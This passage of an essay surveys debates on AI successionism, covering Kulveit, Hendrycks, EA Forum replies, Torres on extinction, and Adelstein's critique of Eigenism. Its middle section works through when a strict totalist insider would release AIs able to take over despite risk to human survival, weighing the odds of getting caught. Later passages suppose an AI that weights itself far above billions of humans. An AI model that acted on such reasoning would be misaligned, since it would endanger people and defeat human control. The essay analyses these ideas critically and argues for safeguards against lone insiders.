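Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why such ideas appeal to people, whether or not they are true. He argues that they relieve a painful conflict. Many people who make AI more powerful know the argument that it could escape human control, yet they want to see themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear being on the wrong side of history, and remember that technology has usually made life better.

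A successful ideology would let these people believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does this by presenting human replacement as progress. Kulveit thinks people assemble it from familiar ideas, such as shame at humanity's cruelty, the campaign against speciesism and the image of AIs as children. AI chatbots may also spread milder versions, because chatbots that seem conscious can win users' sympathy and attention.

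Kulveit predicts that the tension will be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and will grow as it gets nearer. A survey could test this by comparing staff at AI companies with other programmers over several years. He gives examples and a mechanism in his essay, but no measurements. He also says that people resolve the tension in other ways, such as telling themselves that it is better if responsible developers get there first, and that successionism is less common.

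A critic objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Safety advocates can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the belief that AI will bring doom, and agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples. The criticism is fair, because a comforting belief may still be true.

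He does answer the arguments briefly in an appendix. He argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding whether to hand anything over, and that successionists would probably have to use force or trickery because most people want their children to inherit the future. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some future succession might be good, then acting as if they had defended the kind that current AI development is likely to produce. A totalist could accept all these points and still want a digital future later.

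### When protecting humans makes a digital future less likely

Hendrycks grants that utilitarians at AI companies may not want humans to die out, since options like Shulman and Bostrom's 99.99% division would leave humans a small share of the resources. He replies that nobody controls the future that precisely, and that protecting humans might reduce the chance of a vast digital civilization. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of every part of society. A utilitarian insider who thought this would lock in a bad future might release AIs able to take over, even if that endangered human survival.

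Suppose the choice looks like this, and that Bostrom's 10³⁸ digital lives per century are at stake:

| | Keep humans in charge | Release the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of a vast digital civilization | 60% | 61% |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 80 million | 800 million |
| Expected digital lives in one century | 6.0 × 10³⁷ | 6.1 × 10³⁷ |

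Keeping humans in charge saves 720 million people in expectation, but it gives up 10³⁶ digital lives in a single century. A totalist who compares only expected lives has to release the AIs, even if keeping humans in charge guaranteed that every living person would survive. In this example, the totalist would favor keeping humans in charge only if it lowered the chance of a digital civilization by less than about one part in 10²⁹, and no real policy's effect could be estimated that precisely.

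Giving humans 0.01% of the resources means 10³⁴ fewer digital lives per century. That is a hundredth of the loss from the safeguard, but still more than a trillion trillion times the number of people now alive. A totalist who leaves humans this share must therefore have some other reason, such as a bargain or doubt about totalism, and that reason might also support the safeguard.

Doubt about totalism can be enough reason not to release the AIs. Suppose someone is unsure whether to accept totalism or a view on which only human survival matters, and scores outcomes from 0 to 1 on each. Releasing the AIs raises the totalist score by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.09, so this person should release them only if more than 90% confident in totalism. By the same method, they should refuse humans the 0.01% share only if more than 99.99% confident. Hendrycks is therefore right that someone might happily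 leave humans a share of the cosmos and still gamble with their survival.

An insider must also consider the chance of getting caught. If a successful release raised the chance of a digital civilization by one percentage point, and a failed attempt led to a crackdown that lowered it by the same amount, even a strict totalist should try only if success is more likely than failure. Usually, safety measures help both humans and digital minds, because an AI that escapes control may feel nothing or create suffering. Conflict is most likely over a permanent ban on digital minds or a permanent rule that AIs must serve humans. By Bostrom's reckoning, a totalist would lose almost nothing from a temporary pause.

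The arithmetic shows what a strict totalist would do in such a situation, but not that such a person works at an AI company or would be willing to deceive colleagues and break the law. Still, the argument gives governments and companies a good reason to make sure no single person could carry out such a plan, even if very few people would want to.

### Replies from effective altruists

The EA Forum member who posted *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* called Hendrycks's essay excellent and well informed, but rejected its conclusions in the comments and said effective altruists simply need good answers ready. One commenter pointed out that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian can also favor human control because AIs might have no welfare, might suffer, or might build a bad future.

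This is a good answer to the claim that utilitarians generally want replacement, but it is less reassuring about what they would do if the doubts went away, which is the case Hendrycks and Panickssery care about.

The same commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because people dislike where it leads, and added that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison shows that a moral view can be unpopular and correct, but it gives less support to replacement. Abolition took away a power that slave owners had no right to, while replacement would take away people's lives. A defender of impartiality still has to explain why the loss of those lives should count for so little.

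Another contributor to the thread wanted a flourishing, sentient superintelligence but thought there must be a way to create one without wiping out humanity. They considered successionism a poor reason to hurry, because a misaligned AI would pursue its own arbitrary goals rather than anyone's well-being. Someone replied that a misaligned AI told to maximize its own well-being might do so and kill humans in the process.

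Elsewhere on the forum, a contributor argued that humans would probably survive most AI takeovers. Keeping them alive would take a tiny fraction of an AI's resources, so even slight concern, nostalgia or an old promise might be enough reason to do it. This makes extinction less likely under many AIs, but not under one that maximizes welfare without exceptions, since it would count even that fraction as a loss.

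### What extinction by AI would destroy

People who agree that extinction would be bad can still disagree deeply about why. The philosopher Émile Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, examined these differences in a 2025 paper on whether and why extinction caused by a superintelligence would be bad. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead.

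On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because something valuable never happens afterwards. Totalists hold this second view, but so do people who mourn the end of art, science or the memory of the dead. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, though most condemn killing anyone to achieve that. The last column below applies these views to an AI that leaves happy successors.

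| View | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone and nothing of value follows | AI kills everyone and happy digital minds follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Just as terrible |
| Further loss, in its totalist form | An astronomical loss | Terrible deaths and an astronomical loss | Terrible deaths, but perhaps no astronomical loss |
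| Pro-extinction | Good | A terrible process with a better result | A terrible process, with a result that depends on the successors |

Torres, who is skeptical that AI will kill everyone, holds an equivalence view with some qualifications. The view still gives a powerful reason to prevent extinction. More than 8 billion people would die, and those who saw it coming might feel a particular despair because they couldn't comfort one another by saying it wasn't the end of the world. No number of happy successors would reduce this harm. An equivalence theorist can therefore condemn replacement as strongly as Panickssery does, without any attachment to the human species.

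Panickssery wants humanity to have descendants, but an equivalence theorist like Torres sees nothing bad about humanity ending peacefully and voluntarily. The drawback of this view is that it gives no grounds to object if an AI uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children.

Torres also points out that Greaves and MacAskill use "human" in a broad sense that can include digital descendants. Two people could then agree to prevent human extinction even though one wants to save *Homo sapiens* and the other would accept digital descendants instead. Torres calls such agreement superficial.

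### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative to utilitarianism is a theory that makes concern depend on connection. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats a person's identity as a pattern of information that other beings can share to a greater or lesser degree. An agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, weighted by how connected each one is to the agent's own pattern:

value of an outcome = Σ c × w

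Here w is a being's well-being and c is its connectedness to the agent. If c is 0.5 for a parent's child and 0.001 for a stranger, saving 50 units of the child's well-being counts as 25, while saving 50 units for each of two strangers counts as 0.1. An egoist would set c to zero for every being but themselves, and a utilitarian would set it to the same value for all beings.

Eigenism measures connectedness with a method from game theory that divides credit among overlapping contributors, so identical copies share one mind's weight. This blocks the simplest argument for a digital population, because a trillion copies of one blissful mind would together count about as much as a single such mind.

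In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Matthew Adelstein first objects to Eigenism on the grounds that similarity doesn't matter morally. The theory gives him slightly more reason to help a stranger who shares his favorite color, if the preference works the same way in both their brains. It also implies that a parent should save a stranger's child over their own if the stranger's child were more like the parent. Adelstein argues that people love their children for the children's sake, not as extensions of themselves.

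The sharing rule also has implausible consequences. If a million copies of Bob divide Bob's weight, torturing all of them is hardly worse than torturing one. If an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere, it might not be bad for everyone on this one to die. Hendrycks presented the rule as an advantage because it makes deleting spare copies of an AI more like closing browser tabs than killing people. That seems reasonable if the copies feel nothing, but much less so if each is in pain.

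Adelstein also says that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern, which makes it resemble a ranking by average welfare. Suppose 100 people have −10 units of welfare each, and someone adds 900 equally connected people with −9 each. The average rises from −10 to −9.1, so the change looks like an improvement even though it only adds miserable lives. Adding happy people can look bad for the same reason if they are less happy than the existing people.

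By Adelstein's account, the sample weights in an appendix to the paper make a person count about 360 billion times as much to themselves as a foreign stranger does. At that ratio, 8 billion foreign strangers would together matter to this person about 2% as much as their own welfare. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* noticed that the family dog gets about 75% of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks describes the estimates as illustrative and says that traits such as race give people only negligible reasons for concern. Even so, the weights are far from the commonsense morality that Eigenism is supposed to capture.

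Eigenism's implications for humans also depend on whose pattern sets the weights. A human who follows Eigenism has a reason to protect humans, but an AI that followed it would start from its own pattern and might care most about AIs like itself. Suppose humans were as distant from the AI as, in the appendix, foreign strangers are from a person. If 8 billion people had 10 units of welfare each, the AI would sacrifice all 80 billion units to gain a quarter of a unit for itself. Developers could avoid this by fixing the weights from humanity's point of view, but the AI would then have humanity's partiality instead of its own.

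Eigenism also does not rule out every digital replacement. An upload could carry almost the whole pattern of the original person and so keep most of the weight. If the upload were also much happier, Eigenism could favor replacing the biological person with it. Panickssery might accept this if the person chose it and the copy was faithful, but she would object if someone else made the choice.

Adelstein's objections are much stronger against Eigenism than against partiality. Parents can have special reasons to care for an adopted child who is nothing like them, and a husband can have special reasons to care for a wife whose dementia has erased the memories they shared. These reasons come from the relationship, so they don't depend on how much information two brains have in common. Panickssery's loyalty to her family also comes from relationships. Extending it to 8 billion people she has never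 met is harder, and she relies on readers already feeling that humans are one family.
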